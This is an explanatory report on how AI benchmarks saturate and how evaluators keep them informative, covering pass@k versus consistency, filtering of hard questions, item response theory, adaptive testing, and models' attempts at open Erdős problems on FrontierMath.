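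Models can get credit for faulty tasks, which weakens that argument. In Liu's data, the top ten together solved 449 tasks, but only 418 tasks had no known fault after OpenAI's audit. If the audit was right, at least 31 of the 449 were faulty. The best entries, at 79%, may be close to the highest score possible from sound tasks alone, in which case the benchmark is saturated rather than just stagnated.

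Poor grading can also create ties. Dong and colleagues found 23 of the top thirty agents tied for first. When they used results from stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously accepted repairs, only five agents were tied for first.

### How the measure changes the answer

ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. Dong and colleagues could divide the top ten models into three groups by contest score. When they marked the same attempts as pass or fail, with the median human contestant's score as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became one tied group. Pass-or-fail marking hid the difference between beating the median human narrowly and beating them easily.

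The ever-solved share also depends on the pass mark. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined ten systems' attempts at 450 tasks that involved making software faster. For every task, at least one system produced a working program, so the ever-solved share was 100%. If the program must also match the speed of the reference solution, the share falls to 85% (384 tasks).

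Changing the number of attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose model A has a 90% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and model B has a 50% chance. After ten attempts at each problem, both have solved practically every problem at least once, so their pass@10 scores are almost the same. Their single-attempt scores are still 40 points apart, and A solves 35% of the problems on all ten attempts, compared with 0.1% for B.

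Pass@k is never lower than pass@1, so a benchmark that models have nearly exhausted on single attempts has even less room for improvement at pass@k. But models with similar single-attempt scores well below the ceiling may gain very different amounts from extra attempts. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks, in which they had to find and repair software security flaws without knowing what the flaws were.

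| Agent | One attempt (pass@1) | At least once in four | All four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% |

Opus 5.5 and Astra are three points apart on a single attempt, but more than six points apart at pass@4. Opus solved 33 tasks that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 50 tasks, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. Astra and DeepSeek are almost tied at pass@4. The main difference between them is that Astra is far more consistent, which pass@4 alone would not show.

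Consistency can also distinguish models whose single-attempt scores are close to 100%. Suppose two models each score 96%. One always solves the same 96% of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other has a 96% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. If each model attempts every problem 20 times, the first succeeds all 20 times on 96% of the problems, but the second does so on only about 44%.

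A stricter measure leaves more room for improvement, but it does not necessarily make models easier to tell apart. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.5% of the questions on a reading test correctly, but it got all five questions in a group right only 79% of the time. The next-best model answered 91.6% of the questions correctly. If errors fell at random, scoring whole groups would widen the gap between the two models from 4 percentage points to about 15. But a test of 500 questions would then have only 100 results, so chance would affect the scores more. With either scoring method, the gap would be about two and a half times its standard error.

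### What the ever-solved share adds to a leaderboard

The best single-attempt score on CWE-bench is 67.1%, by Opus 5.5. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of the remaining 33 points is on tasks that no agent has solved. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that 230 of the 250 tasks, or 92%, have been solved by at least one agent. So about 25 of the missing points are on tasks that some agent has solved, and 8 are on tasks that none has. A more consistent agent, or a system that combined several agents and could recognize a correct repair, could gain up to 25 points without solving any new tasks.

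In *KWBench* (2026), a test of office and professional work, by contrast, 110 of the 223 tasks were solved by none of the eight best models, so the ever-solved share was 51%. Another 44 tasks were solved by only one model each, and only two were solved by all eight. A model that reliably solved every task that any of the eight had solved would still fail about half of the benchmark.

The share of problems solved at least once should be reported with the number of attempts. CWE-bench's 92% comes from 44 attempts at each task and would probably have been lower with fewer. Epoch AI's 57% for FrontierMath came from 127 runs, and faulty problems probably made that benchmark look less saturated than it was.

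### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark is a valid test of some skill, near-perfect scores mean that models have that skill. Akhtar and colleagues therefore consider saturation neutral, and a problem only when scores level off for some other reason. Greg Burnham goes further in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* and argues that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem" even if models saturate it before its release, since the result still provides a measurement where there was only a vague impression of progress.

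MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, came close to saturation. Models have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, intended the benchmark to be very hard, but models mastered many of the early tasks while he was still developing it. He and his colleagues learned that AI could already do precisely specified programming work that he guessed would take a person weeks. But he adds that evaluators would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated, because they could no longer track progress or compare the best models.

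Some of the successes behind high scores on SWE-bench Verified may come from memory instead of programming skill. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original repair or the exact task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

Even when a test is valid, its saturation shows mastery only of the kind of task it contains. Burnham thinks models with high scores on GPQA Diamond can answer other questions like those in the test. But scientific research also requires choosing questions, running experiments and noticing when something has gone wrong, none of which a multiple-choice test measures.

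## How are hard problem sets kept informative as models improve?

Evaluators who want a new benchmark to last usually start by discarding the questions that current models answer correctly. This guarantees low scores at release, but the models missed some of the remaining questions only by chance, so their scores rise when they are run again.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert questions from many academic fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* kept a proposed question only if leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts to write such a question produced about 13,000 that passed this test and went to expert reviewers. ZeroBench, a set of 100 visual puzzles, is an extreme case, since all 20 models that its makers tested scored zero.

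MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, used a stricter filter for its Apex set (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). The researchers collected very difficult problems from 2025 competitions and gave each one to four models, with four attempts per model. A problem entered Apex only if all 16 attempts failed, which left 12 problems. Another 48, which some models solved on some attempts, went into a companion set called the Apex Shortlist.

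Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 problems 20% of the time. It attempts each problem once, and the evaluator keeps the 800 or so that it fails, so its score on the new benchmark starts at zero. If the model takes the test again without having improved, its score will rise to about 20%, or 160 of the 800 problems, because of regression to the mean.

In this example, requiring more failures wouldn't help, because every problem is equally hard and the problems that remain are the ones the model failed by chance. Extra attempts are useful when problems differ in difficulty. The table assumes that the model's success rates on the problems are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

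| Failures required to keep a problem | Share of problems kept | Same model's expected score on its next run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 17% |
| 16 | 6% | 6% |

The first successes on a filtered benchmark are therefore weak evidence of progress. In the final round of testing for Humanity's Last Exam, some models answered a few questions correctly, fewer than 10%. Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the test, said this could be due to chance. Phan and colleagues warn against treating small increases in near-zero scores as progress. Luck can't explain later gains on Apex, where the best model had reached 80% by May 2026. On the Shortlist, the best score was 94%.

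The filter also keeps faulty problems, since models usually fail them. If 3% of the 70,000 candidate questions for Humanity's Last Exam had wrong answer keys, and all of those passed the filter, about 2,100 of the 13,000 remaining questions (16%) would have been faulty. The expert reviewers would then have had to find them among the hardest questions. MathArena checked its selected problems by hand for the same reason, which is much easier with 60 problems than with 13,000.

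Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each always solve 50 of 100 problems and never solve the rest, and 30 of the problems they solve are the same. If an evaluator keeps only the 50 problems that A fails, B solves 20 of them and scores 40%, while A scores zero, although they scored equally on the original set. Running A again doesn't change its score. Using models from several developers to filter, as MathArena did, spreads the disadvantage more evenly among those models, but they are still at a disadvantage against any model that wasn't used.

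### Keeping the questions that people can solve

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few colored grids, includes only tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts. This protects well against faulty problems, because two people are unlikely to independently match a wrong answer key. If a model fails one of these tasks, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the task was sound.

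A panel of people scores 100% on ARC-AGI-2 by construction, because the benchmark includes only tasks that people solved, but the average participant solved about 60%. The 100% is the human equivalent of the ever-solved share, so comparing it with a single run of one model would exaggerate the human advantage.

This filter is expensive for problems that take an expert a day, and it excludes everything that people can't do. It also doesn't guarantee that the tasks will be hard for models. Evaluators can add that requirement separately, as Google researchers did in the benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They chose prompts that are simple to explain, straightforward for a person to solve, and surprising when a leading model fails. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

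The 544 prompts are grouped into families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one attempt, and got at least one prompt right in every family. On average, they got all four right in 85.8% of families. This is about what would happen if their mistakes were scattered at random, since 0.97^4 is 89% and 0.96^4 is 85%. If the mistakes had been concentrated in a few families, this score would have fallen much less. The test is therefore nearly useless for measuring what the best models can do at least once, but it still measures how often they make mistakes.

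### Replacing questions by date

A model can't have memorized a question written after its training ended. LiveCodeBench records the publication date of each programming problem, so evaluators can score a model using only problems published after its training data ends. LiveBench regularly replaces some of its questions, and MathArena adds new competitions as they take place.

When the questions change, scores from different dates are no longer directly comparable. If the best model scores 80% on the spring questions and a newer one scores 75% on the autumn questions, the newer model may be worse, or the autumn questions may be harder. Running both models on both sets would show which is true, but this doubles the work, and the older model has an unfair advantage if it is updated with the spring questions in its training data. Small sets make the comparison even harder. The 2026 AIME has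 only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

Replacing old questions with new ones protects against memorization, but the new questions aren't necessarily harder, so evaluators need something else to keep up with real progress. MathArena used fresh competition problems, yet models had largely mastered its competitions within a year, and GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 editions of both AIME and HMMT. The project still maintains only one test from its original benchmark, Project Euler, a series of mathematical programming problems that gains a new one each week. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists LiveCodeBench among its retired tests.

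MathArena has since moved towards research mathematics. For its ArXivMath test, a language model turns the abstracts of recent papers into questions with a definite answer, and people check the results. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on it in the spring of 2026. The researchers don't let models search the web, because the answers are in public papers. This makes the test less realistic, since a mathematician using the same model would let it search. The researchers accept this because new papers provide a continuous supply of questions.

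### Harder tiers, cleaner subsets and new versions

Adding a harder tier, such as FrontierMath's Tier 4, makes it possible to measure further improvement in the best models without changing the older test, so earlier scores remain valid. But scores on the two tiers aren't comparable, and a tier of 48 problems gives noisy results.

An evaluator can also make a test harder by removing the easy questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, for version 5 of its Intelligence Index. It removed the 30 questions that seven leading models had each solved on all five attempts, leaving 40 in the index. This filter is much less sensitive to luck than keeping every question that one model fails once, because a question is removed only if all 35 attempts succeed.

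Removing those questions makes the gaps between models look larger. On the 40 hard questions, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both also solved the other 30, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points. Astra solves about 11 more questions than Kimi in both cases, so the hard subset is no better at showing which model is stronger. It does avoid running 30 questions that don't help compare these two models, though they might have helped compare weaker ones.

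Removing bad questions from a test makes failures more meaningful. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam from the same organizations, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. A single overall score wouldn't show that the gap is in knowledge. Opus 5.5's overall 68% can't be compared directly with the 8% that the best model scored on the original exam in early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, but some of the 60-point difference may come from removing bad questions.

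The best way to measure the effect of a revision is to run the same models on both versions. Artificial Analysis did this when it removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination, and repaired ambiguous ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version, with a median change of 0.6 points, so readers can treat old and new scores as roughly equivalent. They can't do this with FrontierMath, where corrections changed some scores greatly.

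The same problem affects an index that combines several tests. The best open-weight model, meaning one that others can download, trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and by 12 points on version 5. The new tests presumably caused most of this increase. The old ones may have been too easy to show the full gap, or the new ones may emphasize skills in which open-weight models are weaker. Artificial Analysis also made private questions a larger part of the index, which would lower the score of any model trained too closely on public tests.

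Changing tests less often avoids these breaks but keeps outdated tests in use. Artificial Analysis (2026) had held back updates during several major model launches to keep the index stable. In September it brought some changes forward because models were improving quickly, and dropped GPQA Diamond, which it considered saturated. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. If an evaluator has published such a rule, readers also have less reason to suspect it of changing the test to favor a particular model.

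### Which questions are most informative?

Item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists developed for human exams, gives a more exact answer to the question of which problems are worth keeping. It puts the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions on the same scale. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

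Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which controls how sharply the success rate rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units above succeeds 95%.

Now compare two models with slightly different abilities. The difference in their success rates is proportional to the slope of the curve, which is aP(1 − P). The random variation in a single answer has a variance of P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the slope by this variance gives the amount of information that the question provides about ability:

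a²P(1 − P)

A question provides the most information about a model's ability when P, the probability that the model solves it, is one half. A question that a model almost always or almost never solves provides very little information, because two models of similar ability will nearly always get the same result.

| Model's success rate on each question | Information, compared with a 50% question | Questions needed to match 100 at 50% |
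|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 20% or 80% | 64% | 156 |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 526 |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 2,525 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.4% | about 25,000 |

The table assumes all questions have the same discrimination and that guessing never works. On a four-option question, the most informative success rate is about 68%, because some correct answers at lower rates are lucky guesses.

How informative a problem is depends on which models are being tested. A problem that today's best model solves once in a hundred attempts is almost useless for comparing it with its closest rivals, but may be ideal for comparing models a year later. Problems that are solved only occasionally are therefore a reserve for testing future models. A benchmark with a single-run score of 30% and an ever-solved share of 57% has a sizable reserve, provided the rare successes are real. Problems that no model has solved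 may also become useful, unless they are faulty.

### Choosing questions during the test

If the best questions depend on the model, models don't all need the same ones. Many human exams already adapt to the person taking them. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply this to language models. They first used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six well-known benchmarks. To test a new model, their program asks a question, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and then picks the unused question that provides the most information at that level. It repeats this until it has asked a fixed number of questions.

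Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models at many points during training. In a simulation with HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very hard by the end, so a fixed selection couldn't have suited both stages.

To check whether the scores applied beyond the test, the researchers used them to predict how models would rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. With ten questions, the adaptive method's predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an existing method that chose ten representative questions. The advantage was smaller against methods that used more questions. One with 143 questions predicted rankings about equally well (8.7 places against 8.6), although its scores fluctuated about three times as much between neighboring points in training. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice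 test, the adaptive method gave more valid and more stable results than random selection with 50 times as many questions.

Discrimination also helps to find faulty questions. On a sound question, stronger models should succeed more often than weaker ones. If they don't, the answer key may be wrong, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the questions with low discrimination were mislabeled. An auditor could therefore use low discrimination to find suspicious problems, even if some models have received credit for them. The adaptive method rarely picks these questions because a question's information depends on the square of its discrimination.

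The method assumes that a single ability explains a model's results on each benchmark, and that, at a given ability level, a model's answer to one question doesn't affect its chance of getting another right. It also assumes that a question's difficulty stays the same for new models. A model that has seen a hard question in training will answer it easily, and the method will then overestimate the model's ability. If no earlier model has solved a problem, the old results show only that it was too hard for those models, so its estimated difficulty depends heavily on the assumptions built into the calculation.

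Adaptive testing can't extend a benchmark beyond its hardest questions, either. If a model answers all of them correctly, the results are equally consistent with any sufficiently high ability. The method is most useful when a test has far more questions than an evaluator can run. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to tests of model safety.

### Joining old and new tests on one scale

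The same mathematics can link a saturated benchmark to its replacement, as long as some models have taken both. Suppose one model scores 95% on the old test and 50% on the new one. With a slope of 1 for both tests, the model's ability is 2.9 units above the difficulty of the old test and equal to that of the new one, so the new test is 2.9 units harder. A later model that scores 95% on the new test is another 2.9 units better. It would score 99.7% on the old test, so that test would hardly show the difference between the two models.

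*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to combine many benchmarks, and is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of model capability. It fits the curve to whole benchmark scores instead of individual questions, with one capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The data had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method works even if most models haven't taken the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap.

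Only differences on this scale are meaningful, so its zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The scale allows comparisons that no single test could support. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while no later model had led for much more than three months.

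Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Two models with the same capability may therefore be good at quite different things, and adding more programming tests to the index would raise Claude's position even if the models didn't change. Some evidence suggests that the number is still meaningful. It closely tracked the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and explained 85% of the variation between models on a logarithmic scale.

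Scores close to the top or bottom of a test are unreliable for linking it to other tests. In the example above, if the first model had scored 97% on the old test instead of 95%, the estimated gap between the tests would have grown by 0.53 units, about as much as a year of progress. A difference of two points can easily be chance. Linking through many models and tests reduces this random error, but it can't remove a consistent error. If 10% of a benchmark's problems are faulty and no model gets credit for them, even a perfect model scores 90%, and the curve would place it only 2.2 units above the test's difficulty.

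Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was among the hardest in their analysis, but a model scored 100% on it less than a year later. Some of its apparent difficulty came from errors in the problems, which the calculation could not distinguish from hard mathematics.

MathArena uses a similar statistical model of individual questions to estimate how an AI model would have scored on tests it never took. This saves money and lets the project publish one average for every AI model. But an estimated score mostly reflects the pattern in other models' results, so it can't show that a model is unusually good or bad at a test it didn't take.

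### Longer tasks instead of harder questions

Statistical methods can extract more information from existing questions, but someone still has to write new ones that the best models fail. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the usual method of building a reasoning test no longer works. That method was to write text-only problems that were easy to grade, took human experts several hours, and were harder for models than for people. Epoch AI proposed, among other changes, making the tasks much longer.

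Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. On single steps, the two would look almost identical. The gap is smaller on real tasks, where a model can notice a mistake and fix it, but short questions barely test that useful skill.

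In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark, models work on their own for weeks at a time to rebuild programs, some of which have tens of thousands of lines of code. Many of its early tasks proved too easy, but the best score in July 2026 was 56%. Another Epoch AI benchmark, EBR-bench, tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game repeatedly. A set of separate questions couldn't test this, however difficult they were. By July, the results showed little evidence of such learning.

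Long tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators use fewer of them. Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific work done on a computer, has 70 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each of them three times. The top three models score 63%, 59% and 58%. With so few tasks, the standard error of each score could be as high as 6 percentage points, so a different set of similar tasks might well have changed the order.

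The expense also makes it harder to find out which tasks models can solve at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $10 per task on average across the Intelligence Index. At that price, a hundred attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $70,000 for one model, and tasks that run for weeks would cost far more. If evaluators make only three attempts at each task, a model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 86% chance of failing all three. The ever-solved share on such benchmarks will therefore miss many rare successes that evaluators would have found on a cheaper test, where they could make more attempts.

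Grading also becomes harder. MirrorCode can check a program automatically because there is an original to compare it with, but most work that takes weeks has no such reference. Epoch AI suggests using existing human judges where possible, such as the reviewers who choose the best paper at a conference. These judges would probably have time to grade only a few attempts.

When a model fails a long task, it is also hard to tell why. The model may have reasoned badly, lost track of its plan or misread an instruction on the first day. For this reason, Epoch AI still sees a role for shorter reasoning tests, which can show whether a model can solve the kinds of problems that come up during a long task.

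## What does one solution of an open research problem show?

On an ordinary benchmark, a correct answer is useful only as evidence about the model, because the problem's author already knows the answer. Solving an open problem also adds to mathematical knowledge. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962. It states that a graph (a network of points joined by lines) with enough lines for its number of points must contain every tree (a branching network without loops) of a given size. Astra found a proof in one of three attempts. The proof is correct despite the two failures, and people can use the theorem without Astra having to prove it again.

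Mathematicians who want the theorem can ignore pass^k, because a Lean check identifies the successful attempt. But anyone who wants to know how good Astra is at open problems needs to know about the failures too.

Further solutions of the same problem can be valuable too. Another of Erdős's problems concerns how many different primes divide at least one of the pairwise sums of n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra found three distinct proofs, which guarantee at least n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2) primes, up to a constant factor. All three answer Erdős's question, but stopping after one success could have left only the weakest theorem.

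A correct proof may also do little for the field until people understand it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that mathematicians should consider a proof incomplete if no human can explain it properly, even if a computer has verified it. He wants other mathematicians to absorb a result, connect it to earlier work and eventually teach it. Mathematicians have barely begun to do this with Astra's proofs.

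### Four objections to announced successes

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, writes that most public evidence about AI and research mathematics does not come from controlled experiments. He objects that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost, the amount of human help, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

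Unreported failures make it impossible to calculate a success rate. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. The ten solutions could therefore have come from 12 attempted problems or from 1,000.

The cost is misleading for the same reason, since it covers only the problems that the model solved. Willison took OpenAI to mean that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten solutions, at the token prices of an older model.

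Human help can include choosing which answer to submit. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the first set of problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on their own research questions. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts, and that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

The best-known example of the last objection is from October 2025, when an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about.

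OpenAI disclosed more when it published results on 372 open problems in October 2026, including that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. OpenAI also disclosed that a result took about three hours of computing on average, but its proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, one of the most important results, did not come from the standard procedure. It published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't judge how much human guidance went into the rest.

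### A fixed list of 68 conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark designed to answer these objections. Bloom's website listed 652 open problems in August 2026. From these he chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, requiring that a human solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal. The chosen problems are stated as 68 conjectures in Lean. Three of these are alternative answers to one problem, so proving any of them would settle all three.

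Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It works alone and without internet access, but has mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. A separate program checks that the submission proves or disproves exactly the original statement, without extra assumptions.

The fixed list makes failures visible, the budget limits the cost, and the published scaffold excludes human guidance. Because the problems were open, no model could have memorized a complete solution. A model may still combine known results, as researchers normally do, which makes it hard to judge how original a solution is. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth objection to Tao's four, that announcements rarely compare models on the same problems. They address it by giving every model the same test.

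GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models tested (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes AI breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon". Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this caliber before the test.

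The exact score depends on the budget. Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this result because it exceeded the $300 limit. With a $500 limit, Astra would have scored 4%. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated costs using an older model's token prices, which were about half of Astra's. Attempts could therefore cost well over $500 at Astra's actual prices.

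The Lean requirement probably lowers scores as well. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points in the plane, with an 18-page argument. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result missing from Lean's standard library. A model could therefore find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures but use up its budget before finishing the Lean proof.

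### Five problems solved, and what the failures cost

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the scaffold. Astra solved three more conjectures, bringing its total to five. The table shows how often it succeeded, counting the benchmark run. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each success rate, assuming for simplicity that the attempts were independent and made under the same conditions.

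| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74, on coloring nearly two-colorable graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 54% to 100% |
| #126, on primes that divide sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 40% to 100% |
| #1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 7% to 93% |
| #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1% to 91% |
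| #571, on how many lines a graph can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1% to 91% |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, so around 98% of the money went on attempts that didn't produce a solution. If Epoch AI had reported only the cheapest success on each problem, the five solutions would seem to have cost $1,586 in total.

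The repeats also make the comparison between models more convincing. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at #74 and #126, while the four other models failed both conjectures in their single attempts. Two successes against none is weak evidence when comparing two models, because a model that solves each problem half the time will fail both in one run out of four. If all four other models had that success rate, they would all fail both problems only about 0.4% of the time.

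After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of #74 used three distinct arguments. Its two disproofs of #1 were essentially the same.

Three attempts each at #548 and #571 are too few to tell whether Astra is fairly good at these problems or was very lucky. Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, two to five at each, and all of them failed. In total, Astra succeeded in two of 178 attempts at 58 conjectures, or 1.1%. It may have a success rate of about one in three on #548 and #571 and almost no chance on the other 56, or it may have about a 1% chance per attempt on all 58 and have happened to solve these two. A few hundred more attempts at each of the other 56 would solve almost none of them in the first case and nearly all of them in the second.

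The 172 failures make it unlikely that Astra could solve many of the other conjectures even occasionally. If it had a 10% chance of solving each of ten of the 56 on any attempt, all 30 attempts, three at each, would fail only about 4% of the time. With five such conjectures, that chance rises to 21%, so there could easily be a few that Astra can solve occasionally but didn't solve in these attempts.

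Astra's repeated failure on a problem was also a poor guide to how long the problem would remain open. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's October release. That is 12 more than Astra had solved by the time of the paper. Astra had failed repeatedly on all but seven of the 63 conjectures it left unsolved, so at least five of those 12 were ones it had repeatedly failed to solve.

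The 25% that people and AI systems have solved is not comparable to Astra's 3%, because it includes solutions found by any method and on any budget, and nobody has counted the attempts. Later models may also learn the published solutions in training. Epoch AI therefore plans to compare models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended, so the benchmark will shrink as more conjectures are solved.

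### When "solved" and "worth solving" change

Epoch AI's other collection of open problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, shows how judgments about a solution can change. Custom programs called verifiers check proposed solutions.

GPT-5.4 Pro was the first AI system to solve one of them, in March 2026. The problem, from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, was to find large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that avoid a certain property. Brian and Larson had tried to solve it several times and failed. Brian called the solution exciting and planned to publish it. At the time, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* listed the problem as "Moderately Interesting", the lowest of the collection's four levels of importance.

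After one model had solved the problem, others solved it too. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the problem in two of four attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in one of four. Three older models each failed all four attempts. Epoch AI did not check whether the successful models could also prove the general result.

In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it did not meet the minimum standard of importance, and said this was true regardless of the AI solution. A likely reason is that the conjecture dates from 2019, while even the lowest level now requires a problem to be at least ten years old and two independent teams to have failed to solve it. Epoch AI had removed a different problem in March, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right.

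These decisions may be correct, but their timing is a concern because the record will understate what AI has achieved if evaluators examine a problem's importance more closely once a model has solved it. Evaluators can best prevent this by applying the same standard to every problem in the collection, including unsolved ones.

In July, Epoch AI removed two more problems because their verifiers could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. One problem was to find an algorithm that decides whether changing a single crossing can untie a given knot. Epoch AI had rated this problem a potential "Breakthrough", the highest level, when it launched the collection. The verifier could have accepted an algorithm that did not solve the problem or rejected one that did.

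It can also be unclear who solved a problem. In August, researchers working with AI found the degree-23 polynomial that one of the problems asks for. One of them considered it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI listed the problem as solved by humans, because its rule was to credit AI only when the core ideas were unambiguously the model's. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with solving another problem that three people had worked on with Claude.

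The rule left no good category for solutions that people would probably not have found without AI. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label and applied it to several problems. It suggested counting these problems as solved by AI in any analysis that allows only two categories. This relabeling can raise the count of AI solutions even when no new problem has been solved.

Failures on these problems are even harder to interpret because some of the problems may be impossible. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of them have no solution that the verifier could accept, which would be 5 to 20 problems in a set of 50. The object that a problem asks for may not exist, or it may be too large to check. Epoch AI removed a problem for the second reason in September. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this difficulty because a model can disprove a conjecture instead of proving it, although some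 conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's standard axioms.

Formal statements can still express the wrong question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The system settled nine statements covering seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. Some statements were parts or variants of a problem, and in one case the answer depended on the meaning of "density".

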